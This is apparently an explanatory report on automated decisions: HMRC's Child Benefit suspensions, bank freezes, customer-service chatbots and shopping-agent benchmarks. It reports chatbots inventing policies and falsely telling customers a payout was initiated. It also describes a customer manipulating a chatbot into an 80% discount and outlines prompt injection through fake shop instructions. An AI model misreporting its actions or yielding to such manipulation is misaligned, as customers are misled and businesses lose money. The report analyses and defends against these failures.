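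These demands were hardest to meet for people who had never travelled, because they had no return ticket to show. Pearson thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until her money failed to arrive. HMRC reinstated her payments a week after she got in touch. Under its procedure, her benefit would have ended if she had not responded. A family that has emigrated may well not answer a letter sent to its old address, but neither will a parent who never received the letter, distrusted it or gave up on the form.

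Before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden". It argued that this was better than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly, since the travel data allowed it to contact fewer than 2% of claimants. That comparison covers how many people HMRC contacts but not what happens to them. Losing the money before confirming eligibility can be much worse than having to confirm an address once a year.

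A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so an eight-week suspension would leave it about £360 short. HMRC later backdated the payments, but by then a family could already have missed rent or taken out a loan to pay it. In The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, Snowden, a Conservative MP, warned that even short suspensions could push poor households into debt or to food banks. HMRC could not give the auditors an average time for reinstating payments. It had completed 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by the end of December, so roughly 1,000 eligible families were still waiting for an outcome in 2026.

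By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. When auditors examined claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low levels of complaints and compensation. These are weak evidence about that experience, because families had to come forward and show financial loss or distress to receive compensation. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during the rollout, nearly one for every payment it suspended.

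### How many suspensions were wrong?

Published counts of people wrongly suspended range from "over 8,000" to 17,048. They come from different dates, some leave out people whom others include, and HMRC got two of the counts wrong.

When the National Audit Office announced its findings, it said that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. That figure most likely covers only the 8,829 people in its report whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through enquiries. The report also lists 5,327 people whom HMRC cleared after bringing back the PAYE check. HMRC had suspended their payments without warning too, so the total in April 2026 was 14,156, or 59% of those suspended.

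The figure of 13,700 comes from HMRC's March 2026 letter to Parliament, which The Detail reported in *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. It counts everyone HMRC had confirmed as eligible by then, including people cleared by the PAYE check. HMRC had found another 9,600 people ineligible and had not yet decided about 500 cases.

In *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2025), a Treasury minister gave Parliament a figure of 14,994 eligible claimants as of 30 November 2025. This was higher than a count made months later, even though the number of confirmed cases should grow as HMRC closes enquiries. The earlier figures wrongly included cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of the March letter, the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

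A letter from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) gives a corrected count of about 10,800 for November. The original November count and the 17,048 reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) were both about 4,200 too high, as would be expected if both included the same unopened cases.

| Published count | Date of the count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
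| 14,994 (Tomlinson) | End of November 2025 | All eligible claimants, plus unopened cases; corrected to about 10,800 |
| 17,048 (Dunton) | End of December 2025 | All eligible claimants, plus unopened cases; corrected to about 12,800 |
| About 13,700 (The Detail) | February 2026 | All eligible claimants confirmed so far |
| Over 8,000 (National Audit Office) | April 2026 | Probably only those confirmed without the PAYE check |
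| 14,156 (National Audit Office) | April 2026 | All eligible claimants confirmed so far |
| About 14,400 (Marks) | 27 July 2026 | All eligible claimants confirmed so far |

The July figure of 14,400 is the best available, although it may include some people who were not entitled. After the problems emerged, HMRC let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents and used a simpler PAYE check that favoured the claimant.

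The count of ineligible families, about 9,300 in July, is also uncertain. It rose from 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 two months later, as HMRC closed most of the remaining cases. Marks had told MPs in January that the claimants in the 5,600 cases then open had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many probably had left, but about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were overturned on appeal, according to The Detail. The total also includes parents who moved abroad and forgot to tell HMRC, so not every ineligible family committed fraud.

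If HMRC had checked PAYE records first, 5,327 people would have kept their money. It would still have suspended payments to 18,467 others, at least 8,829 of whom (48%) were eligible. Restoring the check could therefore solve only part of the problem, because HMRC also stopped the money before asking any questions.

### What did suspending first achieve?

HMRC estimated that the rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had originally expected in the first year. Spread over about 9,500 ineligible claims, that is roughly £6,300 per claim, or more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate presumably includes money HMRC would otherwise have paid out in later years. It is also a gross figure that leaves out HMRC's costs, including the cost of repairing the rollout, and the losses to eligible families.

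HMRC told the auditors that suspending payments immediately was in line with its approach to similar small-scale checks. It also had some reason to think that parents wouldn't respond to a request alone, because few took part when it invited them to telephone interviews during the pilot. In Pearson's case, the letter went unnoticed until the payments stopped.

Asking families first would have cost fairly little, though. Suppose HMRC had paid each of the 9,300 ineligible families for four more weeks while it waited for a reply. If each had two children, this would have cost about £1.7 million, less than 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Some 14,400 eligible families would have had a chance to reply before losing any money. HMRC could wait because it was making small weekly payments that it could stop at any time, whereas a bank that sees a thief emptying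 an account has to act before the money is gone.

HMRC changed its approach in November 2025. In a statement carried by Revenuebenefits' *HMRC* (2025), it apologised and said it would give people a month to confirm their eligibility before suspending any payment. When it restarted the scheme in March 2026, it brought back the PAYE check at the start, added ferry and rail journeys to the travel data and cut the required evidence from four documents to two. The first form now has at most 18 questions, and parents can state that they didn't travel as planned.

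By late July 2026, HMRC had opened nearly 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claims ineligible. The share was 39% in the first rollout, and Marks takes this comparison as evidence that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims. The final share could well be higher, because parents who reply get a decision sooner than those who don't. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November were ineligible. Even so, Marks expects the scheme to save less over five years than the £350 million forecast in 2024.

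### Unequal error rates

Mistakes in the first rollout were more common in Northern Ireland than in the rest of the UK. Marks reports that HMRC investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and confirmed 744 of them (90%) as eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. The same match was therefore much weaker evidence against a parent in Northern Ireland.

The difference arose because families returning through Dublin left no record of coming home, not because of how honestly people claimed. HMRC now excludes Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland. It also excluded those travelling elsewhere for a few weeks, but included them again in April 2026 because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to that in the rest of the UK.

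When MPs asked why the pilot had missed this, Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested that it had probably covered only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. That explanation isn't convincing. If 90% of those claimants were eligible, HMRC would have found about 126 eligible people, compared with roughly 64 at the pilot's overall rate. Even a much smaller gap would have been visible if someone had counted Northern Ireland separately. HMRC seems to have had trouble counting these cases even later. It first reported 346 claimants there in the rollout, then corrected the figure to around 800 in March 2026.

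A new safeguard can also help some groups more than others. The PAYE check can clear a nurse with a monthly salary, but not a self-employed plumber or a parent living on benefits. The Detail reports that self-employed people and those on benefits make up most of the cases. Bringing the check back therefore reduces mistakes, but the families who still have to prove where they live will more often be those without an employer.

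The burden of correcting a mistake was unequal too. An eligible parent flagged for a trip to Spain had to answer 73 questions, while one flagged for a trip to Turkey received the shorter letter. HMRC believes that most claimants received the long form, but could not tell the auditors how many. Before the rollout, HMRC noted in its own assessment that women, minority ethnic groups and non-UK nationals are over-represented among Child Benefit claimants, but said that the scheme did not target them. An overall error rate cannot reveal a problem like the one in Northern Ireland, and the National Audit Office recommended that HMRC analyse how the risks of fraud and error vary between groups of claimants.

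### A frozen account without an explanation

HMRC told parents which trip had made it suspicious, so the woman who never went to Norway could say so and explain why. A bank that freezes a customer's account may not even tell them what made it suspicious.

*Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026), an article in American Banker, describes the case of Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 inside, which almost ruined the business, and that the money is still frozen 18 months later. He is suing to get it back and to win protections for other customers. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and they don't establish that an automated system triggered the freeze. A bank may act on a fraud score, a fixed rule, a report from someone else or an employee's own suspicion.

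If Horn is right about the facts, the length of the freeze is the most serious part of the case. Freezing an account for two days while an analyst checks invoices may be reasonable even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but after 18 months the initial suspicion is no longer enough to justify the harm. A small business may need the money to buy stock or pay wages, and returning the money later cannot restore lost sales.

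Financial-crime rules can prevent a bank from explaining its decisions to a customer. US law requires banks to report suspected money laundering to the Treasury and forbids them to tell the customer about the report. The UK has a similar offence, called tipping off. Secrecy matters because a launderer who learned about a report could move the rest of his money or warn his partners before investigators reached them.

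These rules restrict what a bank can reveal about a report, but they don't require silence with every customer. A bank can often still ask for documents or explain how to complain. But employees may not know how much they can safely say, and giving a precise reason for a freeze could reveal that a report exists. Banks also have their own reason to be vague, since a thief who learns which pattern set off an alert can avoid it next time. As a result, customers can't tell whether a bank is withholding an explanation by choice or because the law requires it.

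Either kind of silence makes it much harder for an honest customer to correct a mistake. A precious-metals dealer might explain an unusual payment in five minutes by showing an invoice, but only if he knows which payment caused the problem. Otherwise he has to guess, or send the bank everything he has. Someone who can see the evidence has to look for the mistake on his behalf, and a bank employee who only repeats that the account is under review can't do that. Customers' legal rights are a separate matter, as are cases where a court or regulator may see evidence that the customer can't.

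### When fraud gets through

When a system misses a fraud, nobody sends the victim a letter. She may find out when her balance is too low to pay the rent, and by then the money has often moved through several accounts. HMRC could backdate Child Benefit because it still had the money, but a bank usually can't recover a scam payment it has let through. Customers bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers. The average fraudulent transfer in the European figures for 2024 was €2,155, which is more than a UK family receives in Child Benefit for one child in a year.

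Missed fraud can also spread to new victims. A wrongly frozen account mainly harms the customer and the people who depend on her, but each new payment into a criminal's open account may come from another victim. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B Compliance Failure Puts Board In Spotlight* describes how, in 2022, compliance staff at Bank of America wanted to close the suspicious accounts of a large online car auction customer that had already attracted more than 100 fraud complaints. Complaints are not proof, but waiting for proof in such a case risks letting many more people lose money. Horn's complaint also concerns Bank of America. A policy that made every freeze harder could help customers like him but leave scam victims worse off.

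When benefit fraud is missed, the loss falls first on taxpayers. Child Benefit overpayments from fraud and error came to about £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. Dunton (2026), in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown*, puts overpayments across the benefits run by the Department for Work and Pensions at £9.5 billion in the same year. Better fraud detection would not recover all of this, because the total also includes honest mistakes by claimants and errors by officials. MPs wanted the department to do more about its own staff's mistakes. The government could spend any money that better fraud detection did recover on people who are entitled to it.

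The Child Benefit pilot gives a rough idea of how many ineligible claimants HMRC had been missing. HMRC found 2,245 in a random sample of 200,000, or about 1.1%. At that rate, there would be around 77,000 among all 6.9 million families. The true number could be lower, because HMRC counted some people as ineligible after they failed to reply, or higher, because the travel data must have missed some families who had left. Either way, HMRC was right to look for a better method than waiting for people to report that they had left.

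An undetected overpayment can also harm the family that receives it. HMRC stops the payments when it finds out and may ask for the money back. At 2026–27 rates, five years of payments for one child come to about £7,000. Repaying this is fair for a parent who deliberately kept claiming from abroad, but a parent who believed she was still entitled, perhaps because the rules for people moving to Europe are complicated, faces a large debt that an earlier letter could have prevented.

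The first rollout also led HMRC to miss more ineligible claims. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and deferred about 14,700 waiting matches to the second rollout, which did not begin until March. If 38% of those claimants were ineligible, as in the first rollout, about 5,600 families continued to receive money they were not entitled to. If each family had one child, that would have cost roughly £150,000 a week. HMRC restarted with only 50 enquiries a week, so many of those payments probably continued well beyond March.

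## How do customer-service chatbots work, and how do they fail customers?

People use a customer-service chatbot because they want something, usually an answer or some money, whereas HMRC's data matching and a bank's fraud model act on people who have asked for nothing. The chatbot harms customers when its answer is wrong or they never receive the money.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose our customer wants to return a pair of €80 shoes that arrived 20 days ago, and the shop refunds unworn shoes within 30 days of delivery. She opens the chat window and asks for her money back.

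The shop's software adds other text before her message and sends it all to the language model. The added text includes instructions that the shop has written in ordinary English, such as "confirm with the customer before changing an order", and a list of the tools the agent can use, such as those for looking up an order or issuing a refund. The instructions make some replies much more likely than others, so the model usually follows them, but not always, because it doesn't execute them as a computer executes a program.

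The shop may have hundreds of pages of policy, too many to include every time, so its software searches for the passages that seem most relevant to her message and adds only those. This step is called retrieval. A common method converts the message and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the message's. The model's input will contain the 30-day rule if the search finds the returns page, but not if it finds only the page on exchanges.

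The model then uses a tool call to look up her order, and the database returns the delivery date, the price and the card she used. The model generates its answer in short pieces of text, each a likely continuation of what came before. This process does not compare the finished answer with the returns policy.

To move money, the model has to do more than write an answer. It must make another tool call with the order number, the item and the card, which the shop's software then carries out. That software can include its own checks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests support agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop's exchange tool returns an error if the order hasn't arrived yet or doesn't contain the item, whatever the model has written. But the airline's booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the right number depends on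 the passenger's membership level and cabin. That rule is only in the written policy, so the tool doesn't catch mistakes. A real shop could also program its refund tool to reject any amount above the price paid, or to hold large refunds for an employee to review.

Finally, the tool reports whether the refund succeeded, and the model writes a closing message. Because the refund and the message come from separate steps, a customer can be told that a refund went through when it didn't, or receive one without being told.

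Older chatbots follow a script. The customer clicks through a menu, or the software matches her words to a topic on a fixed list and displays an answer that an employee wrote in advance. A scripted bot can't make up a rule, though its answers may be wrong or out of date. It is also nearly useless for questions nobody anticipated, such as whether a customer can return one item from a two-for-one offer. A language model handles such questions much better because it can write its own answers, which nobody at the shop has approved.

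### Inventing a policy

In April 2025, a developer who used Cursor, an AI programming tool, contacted the company's support and got a reply from a bot named Sam. The reply described a new policy limiting each subscription to one device, but Cursor had no such policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, before the company's co-founder Michael Truell corrected it. He told users they were "of course free to use Cursor on multiple machines".

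A model invents a policy while generating the answer, and this is more likely when the search finds no relevant passage. The model can still write a fluent sentence about what similar companies usually do. Yao and colleagues deleted the written policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, the strongest model in their tests. Its success rate fell only from 61% to 57% in the shop, where the rules are close to common sense, but from 33% to 11% at the airline, where they are more arbitrary. A model that guesses can therefore do well in ordinary cases, and a shop that tests only those cases may not notice the guessing.

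One safeguard is to let the chatbot state a policy only if it can cite a retrieved passage, and to transfer the customer to an employee if it can't. Software can easily check that the passage exists, but checking that it supports the answer is harder because a person or program must again interpret the passage.

### Promising money that never arrives

Robert Brown, a homeowner in Utah, had a broken air conditioner and a warranty from Choice Home Warranty. KSL TV's *What is a company's obligation to customers* (2024) describes how he negotiated through the company's online chat, thinking he was dealing with a person. He turned down an offer that would have left him paying $1,800 and asked instead for the maximum payout of $3,000, so he could buy and install a new unit himself. The chatbot agreed, and he received later messages stating several times that the "payout has been initiated".

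When no money came, Brown phoned. An employee told him that the company had been using the AI for about a week and that it was confusing a lot of people. The company refused to honour the offer, then paid after the TV station got in touch.

The chatbot seems to have made two mistakes, agreeing to a payment the company had not approved and saying that the payment was on its way. The company did not comment, so nobody outside it knows whether the chatbot was connected to a payment system. A chatbot that does have a refund tool makes the second mistake when it writes "your refund is on its way" without calling the tool, or after the call has returned an error.

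False refund confirmations should be among the easiest failures to prevent, since software can record every tool call. The shop can block any message that confirms a refund unless the record shows that the refund went through, or it can have ordinary software write the confirmation instead of the chatbot. This is worth doing because a false confirmation can do more harm than a refusal. A customer who has been refused can complain straight away, while one who expects a refund may wait until the 30 days have passed.

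Agents also leave requests half finished. This accounted for 19% of the GPT-4o failures that Yao and colleagues examined. In one case, a customer wanted to correct a wrong address in all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

### Applying the right policy to the wrong facts

In 2026, a BMW dealership in Toronto used a chatbot called Quinn to negotiate with a customer who wanted to sell back his 2021 car. Quinn offered him C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on it, and booked an appointment to complete the sale. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an employee later spotted the problem and called to withdraw the offer. The dealership reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC asked about the case. The Drive reports that the dealership's sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the customer's debt as the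 price the dealership would pay.

Here the error is in the facts the model receives or in how it interprets them. With the shoes, the chatbot might mistake the date they left the warehouse for the delivery date and refuse a refund that the customer requested in time. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it incorrectly to a particular customer. Quoting the policy doesn't prevent this. If the customer looks up the 30-day rule, she will see that the chatbot quoted it accurately, and she may give up on the refund.

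Mistakes of this kind are common in tests. Yao and colleagues traced 36 failed conversations to the agent. In 55% of them, the agent entered a wrong detail in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In one, the customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the only suitable lamp in stock. Newer models break the rules much less often, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation across the models they tested.

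A shop can avoid some of these mistakes by giving the model less to fill in. If the refund tool needs only the order number and the item, and reads the price and delivery date from the database itself, the model can't get the amount or the deadline wrong, though it can still pick the wrong item.

### Talking a chatbot into a discount

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a story from a small UK business. The only source is a Reddit post by someone who appears to be the owner. A customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

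Such tricks work because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's messages as text in the same input, with no firm barrier between them. A customer can argue, pose as the manager or attempt prompt injection by pasting in a paragraph that looks like new instructions from the shop. (Criminals can aim the same attack at a shopper's own AI assistant.)

Persistent customers can wear down human sales assistants too, but an assistant will recognise someone who comes back for the hundredth time, while a chatbot may start every conversation afresh. If a trick has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt, a person who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

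Limiting what a chatbot's tools can do is more reliable than instructing it not to do something. The UK chatbot could write a coupon code but couldn't make the ordering system accept it, so the owner lost some time instead of thousands of pounds. The customer still had a written offer that the shop refused to honour.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, is the best-known decision on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who needed to travel immediately, or who had already travelled,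 could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. However, the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said that the discounted fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim the discount afterwards. Moffatt bought a flight out for $794.98 and later a flight back for $845.38. He applied for the discount on 17 November, and he and the airline exchanged emails for nearly three months. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund.

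Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It added that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule on the linked page. It also relied on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

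The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers held that a company selling a service to a consumer must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate. He took the airline's first argument to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

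The link to the correct page didn't help the airline either. Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare for a last-minute flight.

The reasoning is weakest on negligence. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a company was careless. Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had built or tested its chatbot, and Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without that evidence. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, thinks the airline might have defended itself by explaining how the chatbot was trained and tested. He adds that the airline did not appear to rely on any disclaimer on its website. A company with better records of its chatbot's training and testing might do better in a similar case.

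Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had claimed $880, but Rivers found that the $380 fares did not include taxes and airport charges. However, the total fares, charges and taxes Rivers lists for the two flights differ by $670.88, so small addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson said that the airline developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. If so, an employee may have written the misleading answer. PYMNTS and many others are therefore probably wrong to cite the case as an example of an AI system making up a policy.

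*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so it binds no other court, even in British Columbia. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says the decision created no new law but reflects how an English court would probably approach a similar dispute. The underlying principle is much older than chatbots. Sookman cites a 1972 case in which a US appeal court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts may well adopt similar reasoning, but know of no reported case there about an AI chatbot.

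A German court went further in June 2026, though in a case about search results. It held Google liable after its AI summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Air Canada had made a similar argument. But the false statements were about the publishers, who had not relied on them, so the ruling doesn't settle when a customer may rely on a shop's chatbot.

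Neither case settles whether a chatbot can commit a company to a deal. Hinojosa argues that it should be able to, under the doctrine of apparent authority. A business that puts a chatbot in its official support channel leads customers to believe that the chatbot can speak for it, and they cannot know which promises the business has authorised. The argument is persuasive in Brown's case, because he thought he was negotiating with an employee. It is much weaker for the customer with the 80% discount, who spent an hour extracting the offer and so had good reason to doubt it.

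Mondaq adds that a company can face claims even if its chatbot had no authority to change a contract, because a wrong answer can still mislead a customer. A chatbot may also fail to pass on a message that should start a legal process, such as a notice disputing a payment. The customer would then think she had met a deadline when she had missed it.

### How often do agents get it right?

In τ-bench, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, a language model plays a customer with instructions the AI agent can't see. The agent has to help the customer through conversation and tool calls while following a written policy. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, but she also wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the agent must make only one change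 to the database, the return of the bottle, and its replies must include both $54.04 and $41.64.

At the end of the test, software compares the database with what it should contain and checks the replies for the required information, so a chatbot that promises a refund without issuing it scores zero. However, a chatbot still passes if it breaks the policy by returning the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm.

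Conversations vary even when the task is the same, so the benchmark also has a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If the agent has a 90% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. To reach 90% for eight in a row, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time. In practice, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are successful, so pass^2 is 62%. They then average this over all the tasks.

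Pass^8 is the chance that eight customers with the same problem all get the right result. It is not a single customer's chance of success, because she asks for her refund only once.

In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%. Some requests must therefore have been much easier for the agent than others, so the average alone is misleading. A shop could test which requests its agent handles reliably and send the rest to its staff.

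Models have improved a lot since then. *τ-Voice*, which extends a successor called τ²-bench to spoken conversations, reports that GPT-5, no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored 85% on 278 tasks in text. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* lists a score of almost 90% for the 2026 model GLM-5, but marks it as unverified. Customers who phone are likely to get worse results, since the voice agents in *τ-Voice* completed only 31% to 51% of the tasks, even with clear audio.

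Scores are also far lower when the policy is long. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with about 700 interconnected documents that an agent has to search while it updates customers' accounts. The best agents succeeded on about 25.5% of single attempts, and their results got much worse over repeated attempts. Sierra, which developed the benchmarks and also builds customer-service agents, later put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

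Better search would solve only part of this. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best models score only about 40% even when the benchmark puts the right documents into their instructions. Most failures in that version must come from misreading the rules, misapplying them or entering the wrong details. *Learning on the Job* describes the bank as typical of real deployments, because most organisations have internal knowledge that a model never saw in training. A shop with two pages of rules on returns is probably closer to the 85%.

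Scores on these tests should be interpreted with some care. An earlier audit found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. In December 2025, one agent's results were removed from *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, because the agent had been given examples that included tasks from the test.

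Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from 2026, five times on each task. They also reworded the instructions and simulated technical faults. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all models, and rewording the instructions still changed the result for many of them. A shop's chatbot might therefore produce different outcomes for "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

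The researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small gains in reliability. This is slightly too pessimistic for customer service, because the weakest progress was on a separate test of general assistants. The airline tasks showed moderate gains, and newer models broke far fewer rules. The models' stated confidence also became a better guide to whether they had succeeded, which could help a shop decide which customers to pass to an employee. But the researchers asked for that confidence only after the agent had finished, when a real refund would already have gone out. They also did not test deliberate attacks, so a good score does not show that an agent can resist a customer who tries to manipulate it.

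### What do shops and customers gain?

The airline took nearly three months of emails to tell Moffatt that its chatbot was wrong. An agent that can look up an order and issue a refund may finish in minutes, even at night or on a Sunday. If it completes 85% of its tasks, it is useful to most of the customers who contact it. It is also cheap to run. In 2024, GPT-4o cost Yao and colleagues about $0.38 per shop task, mostly because the model had to process the policy and the list of tools again at every step.

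Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose an employee costs the shop €2.50 per request and an AI agent costs €0.40, a saving of €2.10. If a wrong refund decision costs the shop and the customer a total of €40, the agent is worth using only if it makes at most about five more mistakes per 100 requests than the employee would. If a mistake about where a parcel is costs €5, the limit rises to 42. The shop keeps the whole saving while the customer bears part of the cost of mistakes, so a shop that counts only its own costs will automate too much.

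A chatbot's resolution rate, the share of conversations it closes without an employee, can hide those mistakes. Suppose a shop's chatbot closes 700 of 1,000 customers' conversations. If 100 of those 700 customers gave up and another 50 left with a wrong answer, the resolution rate is 70%, but the chatbot helped only 55% of customers. Brown's conversation could have counted as resolved when the chatbot agreed to pay him. To find out how many customers the chatbot helped, the shop would have to check afterwards whether they received any money they were promised and whether they had to get in touch again.

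An AI agent can also draft the reply and leave the refund to an employee. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be good enough to help an employee, but not to act alone. The shop loses some of the speed and most of the savings because it still has to pay someone to read each case.

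## What can go wrong when an AI assistant shops or pays for its user?

A shop writes its chatbot's instructions and can limit which tools the chatbot uses, but a customer's own assistant has to work on other companies' websites, where the sellers decide what it reads and in what order.

### From a request to a ticket

Suppose our customer asks her assistant to "book the cheapest refundable flight under €900" to Lisbon on 3 May. The language model has to turn this request into conditions. It can check the date, the refund and the price limit by looking at a single ticket, but it has to compare tickets to find the cheapest. If she leaves out a detail, such as whether she is bringing a suitcase, the assistant has to ask or guess.

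The assistant then searches, either by sending a query to a travel company's database or by using a browser to read pages, type in the dates and click on results. Everything it reads becomes part of the model's input, alongside her request. The assistant opens a few results, compares them and fills in her details. It may then stop and show her the ticket, but if it has her card details and permission to use them, it can pay.

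An AI assistant can't see fares on websites that block it. Amazon blocks Meta's Muse, and Delta and Yelp have also blocked AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. The fare an assistant presents as cheapest may therefore be the cheapest only among companies that allow it access.

### Misreading the request

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in nine simulated marketplaces. In one experiment, the researchers asked for a product with two qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, without saying which mattered more, and then swapped the order of the qualities. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, usually bought whichever of the products it had inspected was best on the quality named first. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.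 A user who asks for a cheap, short flight might therefore get a different ticket from one who asks for a short, cheap flight.

In 23 runs, agents also found the best product but rejected it because they had misread, lost or misjudged an important fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price. In 13 of the 19 settings where these mistakes occurred, another attempt at the same task succeeded, so one good purchase is weak evidence that the next will be good.

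An assistant can also buy the right thing but pay for it in a way the customer didn't want. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical assistant that finds no credit left on a card and moves money from another account to complete the purchase. The customer may have been keeping that money for her rent.

### Steering by sellers and search results

The main experiment in *CAVEAT* measured how far a marketplace can influence what an agent buys. Each of the 52 tasks had about 70 products, exactly one of which met every requirement and was best on every preference. The agents did each task twice, once in a neutral marketplace and once in one that used eight common sales techniques. These included paid placement near the top of the results and drip pricing, which reveals part of the cost only late in the purchase. The products, prices and facts were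 the same in both marketplaces. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of the neutral runs and 17.3% of those with sales techniques.

Li and colleagues also tested the techniques one at a time on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning effort set to low, in 20 tasks from a general shop.

| Sales techniques in use | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|
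| None | 100.0% |
| Paid placement | 63.3% |
| Search ranking that favours some products | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | 83.3% |
| Any one of the other five | 90.0% to 98.3% |
| All eight | 51.7% |

The order of the results caused most of the bad purchases. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, the agents opened its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. The agents had usually opened the page even before the move, so the new position did more than get the product noticed.

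Longer reasoning raised the result with all eight sales techniques from 51.7% to 90.0%, but it didn't help in a larger shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages. There, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of 50 runs with the sales techniques, and it stopped on the first page every time.

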